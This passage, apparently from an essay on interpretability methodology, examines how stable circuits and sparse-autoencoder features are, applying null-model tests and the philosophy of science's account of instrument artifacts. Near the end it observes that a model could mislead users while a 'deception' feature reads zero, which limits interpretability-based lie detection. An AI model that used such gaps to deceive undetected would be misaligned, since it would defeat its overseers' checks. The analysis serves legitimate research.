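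*Certified Circuits* (2026) applied a different procedure to image classifiers and found circuits that overlapped by more than 0.95 between random seeds, even for the least stable kinds of image. Some of the instability in other work therefore comes from the search procedure, not the network.

### When a change of settings changes the question

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of the search for the year task summed the scores across inputs, patched each edge with its average value, and found 28 edges. Another version took the median score, patched with values from the altered input, and found 10 edges, only three of which were among the 28. The index is 3 / (10 + 28 − 3) = 0.086. The difference in circuit size limits the index to at most 10/28, or 0.36, but three shared edges is still very few. The two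 circuits were about equally good, disagreeing with the network on 20 and 19 percent of inputs.

A third version, which changed only the patched values, produced 16 edges with an index of 0.571, which means that all 16 were among the 28. So most of the disagreement appeared when the researchers replaced the sum with the median.

This isn't surprising, because a sum and a median measure different things. Suppose one edge scores 5 on one sentence in five and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.5 on every sentence. The first has the higher mean, 1 against 0.5, but the lower median, 0 against 0.5. More data would make both rankings more certain but wouldn't make them agree. A researcher should use the mean to find edges that matter a lot for some sentences, and the median to find edges that matter for most sentences.

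The low overlap between the variants of EAP shows that "the important edges" is an incomplete description until the researcher says how to measure importance. Méloux and colleagues infer that the variants pick out different artifacts. That may be true of some edges, but the low overlap does not show it, since two sound methods can disagree when they measure different quantities.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a similar problem for GPT-2 small on one task. When researchers varied choices they considered defensible, both the edges and the function of the circuits changed. The circuits were still more alike than random circuits of the same size (instability of 0.27 versus 0.42). They therefore contain some information about the network, but one circuit alone doesn't show which of its parts depend on the researcher's choices.

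### Different sentences, different circuits

Wu and colleagues found variation between circuits that a better score does not remove. They took 1,000 inputs for one task, written from different sentence templates, and identified a separate circuit for each input. For GPT-2 small on the verb task, the circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

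One comparison was between the circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126, or 164 shared edges, compared with about 17 expected for two random selections of those sizes. Despite this overlap, the first circuit did not work on the second sentence. In the full network, the probability of the intended verb form was 0.12 higher than that of the other form. This margin was 0.07 with the second sentence's own circuit and −0.22 with the first sentence's circuit, which means the network favoured the wrong form.

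This looks very different from the average index of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. Several differences in design could explain it:

- Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a data set before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between sentences. Wu and colleagues chose a circuit for every sentence.
- Wu and colleagues' circuits contained hundreds of edges, while most of those that Méloux and colleagues list for these tasks have fewer than 35. A short list may include only the strongest edges, which different sentences are more likely to share.
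- The nearly disjoint circuits came from the verb task, which Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase.
- Wu and colleagues' templates changed the grammar. In "The teachers the parent", the verb that comes next belongs to a clause inside the sentence, and the network has to match it to the nearer noun. In the sentence about senators, it has to match a noun several words back. Someone who reworded one of these sentences would not arrive at the other.

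The two results can therefore both be correct. Networks may use much the same edges for close paraphrases and different edges for different grammatical structures. Wu and colleagues also found less extreme differences in small models trained on computer code, where circuits for different templates had average overlaps between 0.21 and 0.45.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion without patching. Their method works backwards through a single forward pass to identify which earlier outputs caused an attention head to attend to a particular word. They applied it to sentences like the one about Anna, where the right answer can be the first name ("When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom…") or the second ("When Tom and Anna arrived, Tom…"). In GPT-2 small, the circuits separated cleanly into two groups by the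 order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed more and smaller groups according to the wording.

Both groups in GPT-2 small used the same head to move the right name to the output, but the head received different information in each. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the head relied on more general signals about repeated structure. Franco and colleagues regard the language model's descriptions as suggestive rather than conclusive, but the separation into groups does not depend on them.

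A researcher who recorded what passes between the heads here, as well as which heads matter, would have found two circuits instead of one. Franco and colleagues saw the same thing in a multilingual model, which reused components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, although some of the signals between those components were specific to one language.

Wu and colleagues show that a circuit found with a few templates may fail on a new one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits on variants of a task, made for example by adding a third person to the sentence or changing its syntax. A circuit from one variant remained faithful on another in fewer than half of the pairs. Wu and colleagues also conclude that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, because people can express a task in endlessly many ways. Their evidence does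 not quite support this, since a limited number of circuits could cover all those phrasings, and on the verb task a large number of templates produced only two groups.

### Circuits that work equally well

All the variation described so far might come from too little data, different measures of importance or real differences between inputs. But one network may also contain several circuits that reproduce the same behaviour on the same inputs. In that case the circuit is non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not single one out.

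Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what remained. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. These circuits had an average of about 536 possible interpretations each in terms of logical operations such as AND and OR, or 45,543 in total.

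Some of the 85 circuits may differ very little, since adding a useless connection to a working circuit can produce another working circuit. The interpretations are a more serious problem, because many of them attribute different calculations to the same neurons. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. As the researchers widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

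These are toy networks, and a language model has to fit far more into its space, but there is some evidence of the same problem in language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), researchers took small groups of neurons that supposedly produced an answer and tested every subset. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) contains a theorem that two circuits with few edges in common can preserve a model's accuracy equally well, assuming the two sets of edges make nearly the same contribution to the output. The theorem explains what follows from redundancy but does not establish that a given model is redundant.

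More inputs can reduce sampling noise, but they can't resolve non-identifiability. The order of edges A and B was uncertain because the sample was small, and more inputs would settle it. But suppose that two edges carry the same information and the network gives the right answer if either is present. A circuit with either edge alone works, and more inputs would only confirm this. Méloux and colleagues (2026) note that large changes between samples are expected if circuits are non-identifiable, but that sampling noise and approximation errors can also produce them.

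A different experiment can sometimes help where more data can't. The researcher could remove each edge separately and then both together. If the network still produces the answer after either removal but not after both, it has a backup way of producing the answer, and the researcher was wrong to expect a single circuit. The backup is a definite fact about the network that other researchers can confirm.

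This does not resolve every case, because several interpretations may predict the same result for every experiment researchers know how to run. Méloux and colleagues (2025) discuss the pragmatic response of accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. That may be enough for someone who only wants to change the network's answers, but not for someone who wants to use the circuit as evidence for a theory of how networks compute, since the other explanations might support a different theory.

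### One phenomenon, several or a stable core

These results leave three ways to think about "the circuit for a task". There may be no such phenomenon, there may be several phenomena under one name, or there may be a stable core surrounded by edges that vary from run to run.

Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once and found 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared in any of these circuits, far fewer than random selection would have produced, which supports the case for a stable core. But only seven edges appeared in more than 70 percent of the circuits, so if there is a core, it is small.

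*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) turns this idea into a method. It takes a graph of the influences between learned features for one prompt, prunes it at several thresholds and counts how often each edge survives. Edges that always survive form the core, those that survive at least half the time are "contingent", and the rest count as noise. In one analysis, 2.5 percent of the edges were in the core and 73 percent were noise. Patching the core's features had 57 percent of the effect of patching all the features that survived at least one threshold, compared with 20 percent for the same number of random features.

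Parekh varied only the thresholds and used short factual prompts. An edge that survives every threshold could still disappear when a researcher changes the prompt or the scoring method. A core that is stable across thresholds is a better candidate for a phenomenon than a single circuit, but Bogen and Woodward would want it detected by procedures that differ in more than their thresholds.

Even a core that appears for every sentence may not be specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. They first used EAP-IG to find circuits made of attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons. Components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 89 percent of each example's circuit. The circuits therefore looked stable, but removing a task's own circuit reduced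 accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. The components were important for nearly every task. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them multi-layer perceptrons.

When they used single neurons as units, the result was the reverse. Recurring neurons made up only about 4 percent of a typical circuit, but removing a task's own neurons lowered performance by 29 points more than removing another task's neurons. So neither kind of unit gave circuits that were both stable across examples and specific to the task.

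Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with another scoring method, RelP. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task. Bogen and Woodward's warning about results that change greatly with the details of the procedure applies here.

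The case for several phenomena is stronger, at least for the tasks that researchers have studied by sentence type. Using quite different methods, Wu and colleagues and Franco and colleagues both found that circuits group by the form of the sentence. A phenomenon should be detectable by more than one procedure, and this grouping meets that test better than any particular list of edges does. People defined all these sentences as one task, but the network may process them in different ways.

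Circuits with different edges can still be evidence of the same phenomenon. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports functionally interchangeable circuits with different edges in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. To tell whether two circuits reflect the same phenomenon, a researcher can test a circuit found on one kind of sentence on another kind. If it works as well as the circuit found on that second kind, the two lists of edges are probably estimates of one mechanism, or of equivalent routes through the network. If it fails, as the circuit for the sentence about senators did, the researcher has reason to treat the phenomena as separate.

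The claim that a network has exactly one circuit for a task, with a definite list of edges, therefore has little support as a claim about a phenomenon. Narrower claims have more support. For example, one head in GPT-2 small helps move the right name to the output in both kinds of sentence, and the information it receives depends on which name came first. This claim specifies the model, the sentences and the head's role without requiring a complete list of edges.

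## Features as phenomena

Researchers get from activations to a named feature in several steps, some of which rely on assumptions about what features are like, whereas a single patching run gives them an importance score. A feature can still look like a better candidate for a phenomenon than a circuit, because a claim about one direction in one layer doesn't depend on a long list of edges.

### From activations to a label

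Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed a typical procedure with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model:

1. **Collect activations.** They ran 500 million tokens of web text through the model and took the residual stream at layer 12, which has 2,304 numbers for each token.
2. **Train a sparse autoencoder.** Theirs learned 73,728 directions, 32 times as many as there are numbers in the stream.
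3. **Read the top examples.** For a given direction, they collected up to 15 passages that activated it most strongly.
4. **Write a label.** A language model read those passages and described what they had in common, for example "sentiment terms".
5. **Score the label.** Another copy of the language model received the label and 100 passages, half of which activated the direction, and had to guess which ones did. The score is the share of correct guesses, so chance is 0.5.
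6. **Intervene.** They took the network's activations at the word "Paris", replaced the strengths of some directions with their values at "Tokyo", and checked whether the network now placed Paris in Japan while still treating its inhabitants as French speakers.

The autoencoder in step 2 has two parts. An encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of strengths *z*, one for each direction:

*z* = *f*(*Wx* + *c*)

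Training sets the numbers in *W* and *c*, and *f* turns negative values, and in some designs small positive ones, into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

*x̂* = *b* + *z*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>*m*</sub>*d*<sub>*m*</sub>

Each *d* is a learned direction of length 1, and *b* is a constant. Training makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

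loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖<sup>2</sup> + λ(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>*m*</sub>)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength, weighted by λ.

The decoder formula can only scale fixed directions and add them up, so using it assumes linearity. The penalty adds an assumption of sparsity by pushing the autoencoder to use few directions. Some designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the *k* largest strengths, which builds in the same assumption more rigidly.

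The penalty can determine which description of an activation the autoencoder learns. Suppose an activation is (1.6, 1.2) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly with strengths of 1.6 and 1.2 on the first two directions, or with a strength of 2 on the third alone. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.28 for the pair and 0.20 for the single direction, so training favours the single direction even though the activation itself gives no reason to choose either description.

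### What good reconstruction supports

An autoencoder returns a list of active directions whatever the network is like, so the list cannot serve as the independent check that premise 3 of Bogen and Woodward's argument requires. Reconstruction is a better test because it can fail. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fed a trained language model random noise in place of each word, and autoencoders often reconstructed the resulting activations far less well than ordinary ones. Good reconstruction is therefore some evidence that ordinary activations have a structure that sparse sums can capture, but not strong evidence, since a large enough dictionary of directions can fit anything. A dictionary with one direction for every activation in the training data would fit that data perfectly without explaining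 it.

Good reconstruction is even weaker evidence that the autoencoder has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from known directions. They generated 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 at a time, so the assumptions of linearity and sparsity were true by construction. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, four autoencoder designs all achieved an explained variance of about 0.71. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the directions they recovered were among the most common.

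When every direction was equally common, the design that keeps a fixed number of strengths recovered 99.9 percent of the directions, so the task was solvable in that case. The other three designs found almost none of the directions but still reconstructed the activations fairly well, so a researcher who looked only at the reconstruction would not have noticed the failure.

### Random networks and random directions

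A more demanding check is to apply the method to a null model, a case where the phenomenon should be absent. For learned features, the obvious null model is an untrained network.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had the weights the models started with before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, either throughout the network or everywhere except the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. They then labelled 100 directions from each autoencoder and scored the labels.

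In the largest model, the label scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while scores for the trained model with noise as input were close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. The label score can therefore distinguish language from noise, but in a large model it can't distinguish a trained network from a random one.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In the best-performing version, each direction started random and training could move it only a limited distance. This version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85) and label scores (0.88 against 0.90), and matched or beat them at editing facts like the location of Paris.

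These directions were only partly random, because training could change them as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A similarity of 0 means a right angle, and in 2,304 dimensions almost every direction is nearly at right angles to a random one. Because 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 1, a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a target at right angles to that starting point. Training could therefore turn each direction from about 90 degrees away from a useful target to about 53.

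When the researchers fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Learning the directions therefore improved both measures, but it made no difference on a test in which researchers pick the single direction that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews. With one setting, fixed random directions scored 0.70 on this test, the same as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of directions, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

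### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists faced the same problem in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. A scan covers thousands of small regions, and if each has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by accident, about 500 out of 10,000 will pass.

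*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, find plausible explanations in random networks in much the same way. The standard statistical correction for the number of tests is enough to deal with the salmon result. In the harder cases, an effect is much larger than chance but also appears in a random network.

The paper proposes a test for these cases. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* random versions of it, and calculates

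*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 100 random networks does as well, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 12 of them do, *p* is 13/101, or about 0.13, and the result is unimpressive even if it is far above chance.

One experiment used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much more accurately than guessing. But the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random versions of BERT at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

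*The Dead Salmons* also makes a broader proposal, that researchers treat an explanation as a parameter they estimate from a network's activity, with uncertainty attached. They would first state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The best explanation *e* is then the one with the smallest average error:

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of the difference between the network's answer to *q* and *e*'s answer

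This treats features as Méloux and colleagues treated circuits. It also offers a way to avoid the circularity, because researchers can estimate the smallest error that any sparse sum of directions can achieve and compare it with the error of other kinds of explanation. If explanations built from curved surfaces had much lower error at the same level of complexity, that would be evidence against linearity, which an autoencoder alone could never provide.

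The paper holds that an explanation can be correct only relative to a purpose, but that once researchers have fixed the questions and the measure of error, which explanation is best is an objective matter. A similar reply can be made to McAllister, that investigators choose their questions but this choice doesn't determine the answers. Several explanations may still be equally good, in which case the paper recommends reporting all of them.

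### Structure that was already in the text

Defenders of features have a good reply to the results on random networks. Text already contains many patterns, and a random network may preserve them. The pattern that the autoencoder finds would then be real, and the only mistake would be to attribute it to learning.

Heap and colleagues show how this could work. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sparse sum of directions, *x* = *Dz*, where *D*'s columns are the directions and *z* holds their strengths. If the layer multiplies its input by random weights *W*, the output is *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which is a sum of new directions, the columns of *WD*, with the same sparse strengths. Real layers do more than multiply, but in a small simulation the sparse structure also persisted through a random network with two full layers.

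*The Dead Salmons* gives an example, using probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations at their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location. After passing through layers with random weights, the activations still accounted for about 38 percent. In the trained network, the figure instead rose slightly with depth. Most of the geographical information at the last layer was therefore already available in the embeddings, and the layers' contribution is the difference between the trained and the random network.

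Inherited structure is therefore a confounder for the claim that a network's layers learned a feature, as the stray neutrons at CERN were for the claim that neutral currents exist. Researchers can estimate how much of the data it accounts for more easily than the physicists could, because they can make a copy of the network whose layers have learned nothing, while the physicists could not build a bubble chamber in which neutral currents did not exist.

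Heap and colleagues also found evidence that could play the role the bursts' positions played for the physicists. They used entropy to measure how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 if the direction responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. It rose in the later layers of trained networks but stayed lower in random networks, where directions mostly responded to one token or a few. A direction that responds to many different words with a related meaning is therefore harder to explain as something the network merely passed on. High entropy is not enough without a good label score, because the noise control also had high entropy and its labels were useless.

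But the reply covers only part of the evidence. Heap and colleagues also found that random layers seemed to make their outputs sparser, even when the inputs were featureless noise. Some of what an autoencoder finds may therefore come from the way networks are built rather than from the text or training. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each contributes.

### Three claims in one label

Suppose a researcher finds a direction that is active on passages about con artists and forged letters, and labels it "deception". The label suggests that the direction is a stable part of the network and would turn up again in a repeated search. It also suggests that the direction tracks deception in the input, and that the network uses it to represent deception when computing its output. Each of the first two claims can be true when the one after it is false, and all three need different evidence.

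The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle, here the direction, and its content, here deception. The word "feature" makes it easy to miss that finding the same vehicle again does not establish what its content is, or whether it has any.

### Whether the direction recurs

An autoencoder starts training from random numbers set by a seed. If the directions it learns correspond to something definite in the network, training with a different seed should produce the same directions.

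Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that many of the directions one autoencoder learns do not recur in another trained on the same data. They counted a direction as shared if it had the same match in the other autoencoder on two measures, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most 46 degrees) on both. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 directions each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their directions. Two with 131,000 directions each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. When nine autoencoders were trained on the Pythia model with different random seeds, about 35 percent of the directions in one appeared in none of the other eight.

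Many of these unshared directions had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. A clear label therefore doesn't guarantee that a direction will recur, and neither do the usual quality scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Training on 5 million tokens gave fairly similar reconstruction, but in one design for Gemma-2-2B only 2 percent of directions strictly matched those of the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did.

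Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the network truly uses. Their evidence supports this for the dictionary as a whole. It doesn't show that every direction is equally doubtful, and later work suggests that some are much more doubtful than others.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each direction reappeared. Many directions reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. On average, a direction had about a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another run. Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries, which probably explains part of the difference, since they found more overlap in smaller ones.

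The stable directions also contributed most to the network's predictions. When the researchers removed some of them from the reconstruction, the network predicted the next token much worse, while removing four times as many unstable ones made little difference. The factor of four roughly compensates for unstable directions being active less often. Labels for unstable directions tended to mention punctuation and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of these labels, compared with 11 percent of the labels for stable directions.

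Taken together, though, the unstable directions from different seeds occupied much the same region of the space, so they were not just noise. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle. An autoencoder has to describe the circle with directions, but any two directions at right angles in the circle's plane will do equally well, so each seed may produce a different pair. The plane would then recur across seeds even though the directions did not, which makes it the better candidate for a phenomenon.

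A researcher who wants to show that the "deception" direction recurs should therefore train autoencoders with many seeds and report how often it reappears. If it doesn't reappear, the researcher can check whether it lies in a plane or larger subspace that does. Varying the text and the autoencoder design would be a stronger test than varying the seed, because runs that differ only in seed share the same assumptions, much as repetitions of Hertz's experiment would have shared its fault.

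### Whether it tracks deception

A direction could recur in every run and still have the wrong label. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a few striking examples as weak evidence for a label. The evidence is stronger if the label predicts activity on passages that weren't used to write it, and stronger still if it does so on hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the positive cases but lack the property.

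For "deception", the hard negatives would include honest mistakes, jokes, novels in which everyone tells the truth about a crime, and passages that use "lie" in the sense of lying on a bed. The test should also include deceptive passages with none of the usual vocabulary, such as a truthful sentence chosen to mislead. If the direction is active whenever two people distrust each other, a test with random passages might never reveal it, because most random passages don't involve distrust.

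The usual score can also make a label look more accurate than it is, because half the test passages activate the direction. Suppose a label leads to the right guess for 90 percent of both active and inactive passages, for a score of 0.9. If the direction is active in only 1 passage in 200, then 10,000 ordinary passages would include 50 active ones, and 45 of those would fit the label. The label would also fit 995 of the 9,950 inactive passages, so only about 4 percent of the passages that fit it would activate the direction.

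Even a perfect record leaves it unclear what the direction represents. It might respond to text about deception, to a speaker in the text who is deceiving someone, or to deception in the network's own output. Someone who wants to detect lies by the network needs evidence that it responds to the last of these, which web passages about con artists don't provide.

### Whether the network uses it as deception

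*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a property becoming readable in a network's activations from later computation using it. The film review probes show why this distinction matters, since they could read sentiment from a BERT with random weights that did not use it.

To show use, researchers have to intervene. If they replace the activation *x* with the autoencoder's reconstruction, they also remove whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and this may change the network's behaviour too. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing only the part that concerns the feature:

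*x*′ = *x* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*)

Here *D* contains the directions, and *z* and *z*′ are the strengths before and after the edit. If raising the strength of "deception" makes the network warn readers about a harmless letter, and equally large changes in other directions do not, the effect is specific to the "deception" direction.

But the intervention may have worked by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from earlier work by Makelov and colleagues, which a layer with two neurons can illustrate. Neuron A is 1 when a text is deceptive and 0 when it isn't, but no later part of the network uses it. Neuron B is 0 for every text, but if it were above 0, the network would issue a warning. The activation along the direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), is 0.71 for a deceptive text and 0 for an honest one, so it tracks deception perfectly.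 A researcher who copies this value from a deceptive text into an honest one changes the activations from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Neuron B is now active and the network issues a warning, which it never does for deceptive texts without intervention.

Researchers can also wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use a direction, if a backup hides the effect of removing it. It helps to intervene at strengths that occur naturally, and to trace which later components respond to the direction when nobody intervenes. In the example, tracing would show that no later component responds to neuron A.

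To count as a representation of deception, a direction must do more than affect the output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. The third criterion suggests a test using honest texts on which the "deception" direction is active. If the direction causes the network to treat such a text as deceptive, the mistake is good evidence for the label. If the network treats the text only as suspicious or informal, the direction probably represents suspiciousness or informality instead. The paper rejects the third criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to success, but the test would be informative even if a representation doesn't have to be capable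 of misrepresenting.

### The best case for features

The theory of superposition has at least been productive. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) points out that the theory led to predictions in small artificial networks and, within a year, to a tool that researchers could use on real models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the tool finds directions that recur and that matter for the network's predictions.

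The strongest evidence comes from tests that the theory could have failed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that activations are sums of directions with at most *K* active at a time. They prove that if every combination of *K* directions occurs with enough variety, the set of directions is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active directions, and any dictionary with fewer directions in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

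They explain the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree standing alone, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for trees and sidewalks are more efficient once both kinds of scene occur.

The theorem doesn't show that such basic features exist, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. But a related result predicts that as dictionaries grow, they keep the most common features and add rarer ones. Many researchers expected features in a small dictionary to keep splitting into narrower ones instead. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70 percent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072. Dictionaries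 trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, the figure was usually about 1 percent and never above 15.

The prediction could easily have been wrong, so these results support the view that some features are phenomena. They also suggest why other studies found so much instability. The theory guarantees recovery only for common features, and much of a large dictionary consists of rare ones. A feature for deception could well be rare. The results show that the directions recur, but not what the network does with them. The comparison with principal component analysis does not rule out that the shared directions come from patterns in language that a random network would also pass on.

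### The strong feature hypothesis

The evidence supports the modest claim that networks represent some properties as directions and use some of those directions. The strong feature hypothesis is the much broader claim that a network's whole computation consists of operations on such directions, and that each direction has a meaning people could understand on its own. If it were true, researchers could in principle list every feature and check the list for dangerous ones. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that such a check could establish that a model will never lie.

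The days of the week are a problem for the hypothesis that each feature is a single direction, because their representations form a circle. Paulo and Belrose cite research suggesting that networks contain other features that no single direction can capture. A defender can redefine a feature as a direction, a plane or some more complicated shape, but each addition makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

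Some directions may also have a function that no label could describe in terms of the input. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which has no meaning outside the program. If a direction in a network worked like that counter, the passages that activated it most might have nothing in common, and a researcher would probably dismiss it as uninterpretable. *VASAE* (2026) therefore treats naming as a "preliminary indexing tool" and recommends asking which components use a feature and what changes when someone disturbs it.

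A network may not need a feature for everything it can do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can behave as if it followed a rule without containing an explicit statement of it. A chess program might move its knights correctly because of many small mechanisms, none of which represents how knights move. Even when a network has a direction that is active on Arabic text, the direction does not explain how the network recognizes Arabic. The network might use the alphabet or the grammar, and explaining the recognition requires describing the computation that activates the direction.

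The "deception" direction would be a phenomenon by Bogen and Woodward's criteria if it recurred across seeds and designs, passed every test with hard negatives, and was what the network uses when it judges other people's letters. Even then, the network might mislead its users through a combination of ordinary mechanisms for politeness, guessing and agreement while the direction stayed at zero. A researcher therefore could not conclude from a zero reading that the network was not misleading its users.

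## Microscopes and the detection of artifacts

A researcher who finds a direction or a circuit in a network must consider whether the method produced it. Biologists have had the same worry about microscopes for more than three centuries. Their experience is a good test of premise 3 in Bogen and Woodward's argument, that scientists can check whether data are reliable without assuming the theory under test. Biologists came to trust many images before anyone understood how a microscope forms them, but they also believed for years in a structure that was created by the way they prepared their samples.

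### Trust before theory

Ian Hacking published "Do We See Through a Microscope?" in 1981. Its argument also appears in "Microscopes", a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*.

People had good reason to distrust microscopes in the early nineteenth century. The lenses brought different colours to a focus at different points, so a sharp red image lay on top of a blurred blue one. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. Microscopes also produced the appearance of globules, and microscopists were still arguing in the 1860s about whether these belonged to living matter or came from the instrument.

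Better lenses helped, and so did new dyes, because most living matter is transparent. Neither required a correct theory of the microscope. Microscopists assumed that it bends light in the same way as a magnifying glass, and in 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe showed that this was wrong. Abbe studied diatoms, tiny sea creatures marked with very fine parallel lines. When light shines through such lines, some of it goes straight on and some leaves at an angle, an effect called diffraction. For lines a distance *d* apart and light of wavelength λ, the first diffracted beam leaves at an angle θ, where

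sin θ = λ / *d*

With green light (λ = 0.5 micrometres) and lines 1 micrometre apart, sin θ is 0.5, so the diffracted beam leaves at 30 degrees. With lines 0.6 micrometres apart, the angle is 56 degrees, and only a very wide lens will catch the beam. Abbe realized that the lens must catch both this beam and the straight one, because the image forms where the two interfere. A lens that catches only the straight beam will show no lines, however much it magnifies.

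Abbe's theory led to better microscopes, but English makers who relied mainly on trial and error could still make equally good ones in 1910. Biologists also did not discard the observations they had made before 1873. Hacking gives a similar example from the field emission microscope, which produced pictures of ring-shaped molecules. Scientists first took the pictures to be something like shadows and later learned that diffraction produced them, but they went on accepting the pictures.

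These cases support premise 4, that findings mostly survive a change of theory, though two examples cannot show how often this happens. Continued belief in a picture also doesn't prove that the belief was justified, so Hacking needs to explain what justified it, if a theory of the instrument did not.

### Needles, grids and dots

Part of his answer is that biologists manipulate the specimen while they watch it. A biologist can push a fine glass needle into one part of a cell, inject a fluid and see it come out of the needle's tip. If the biologist is clumsy, the cell bursts. Someone who has done this many times has good reason to think that the cell wall is where the image shows it.

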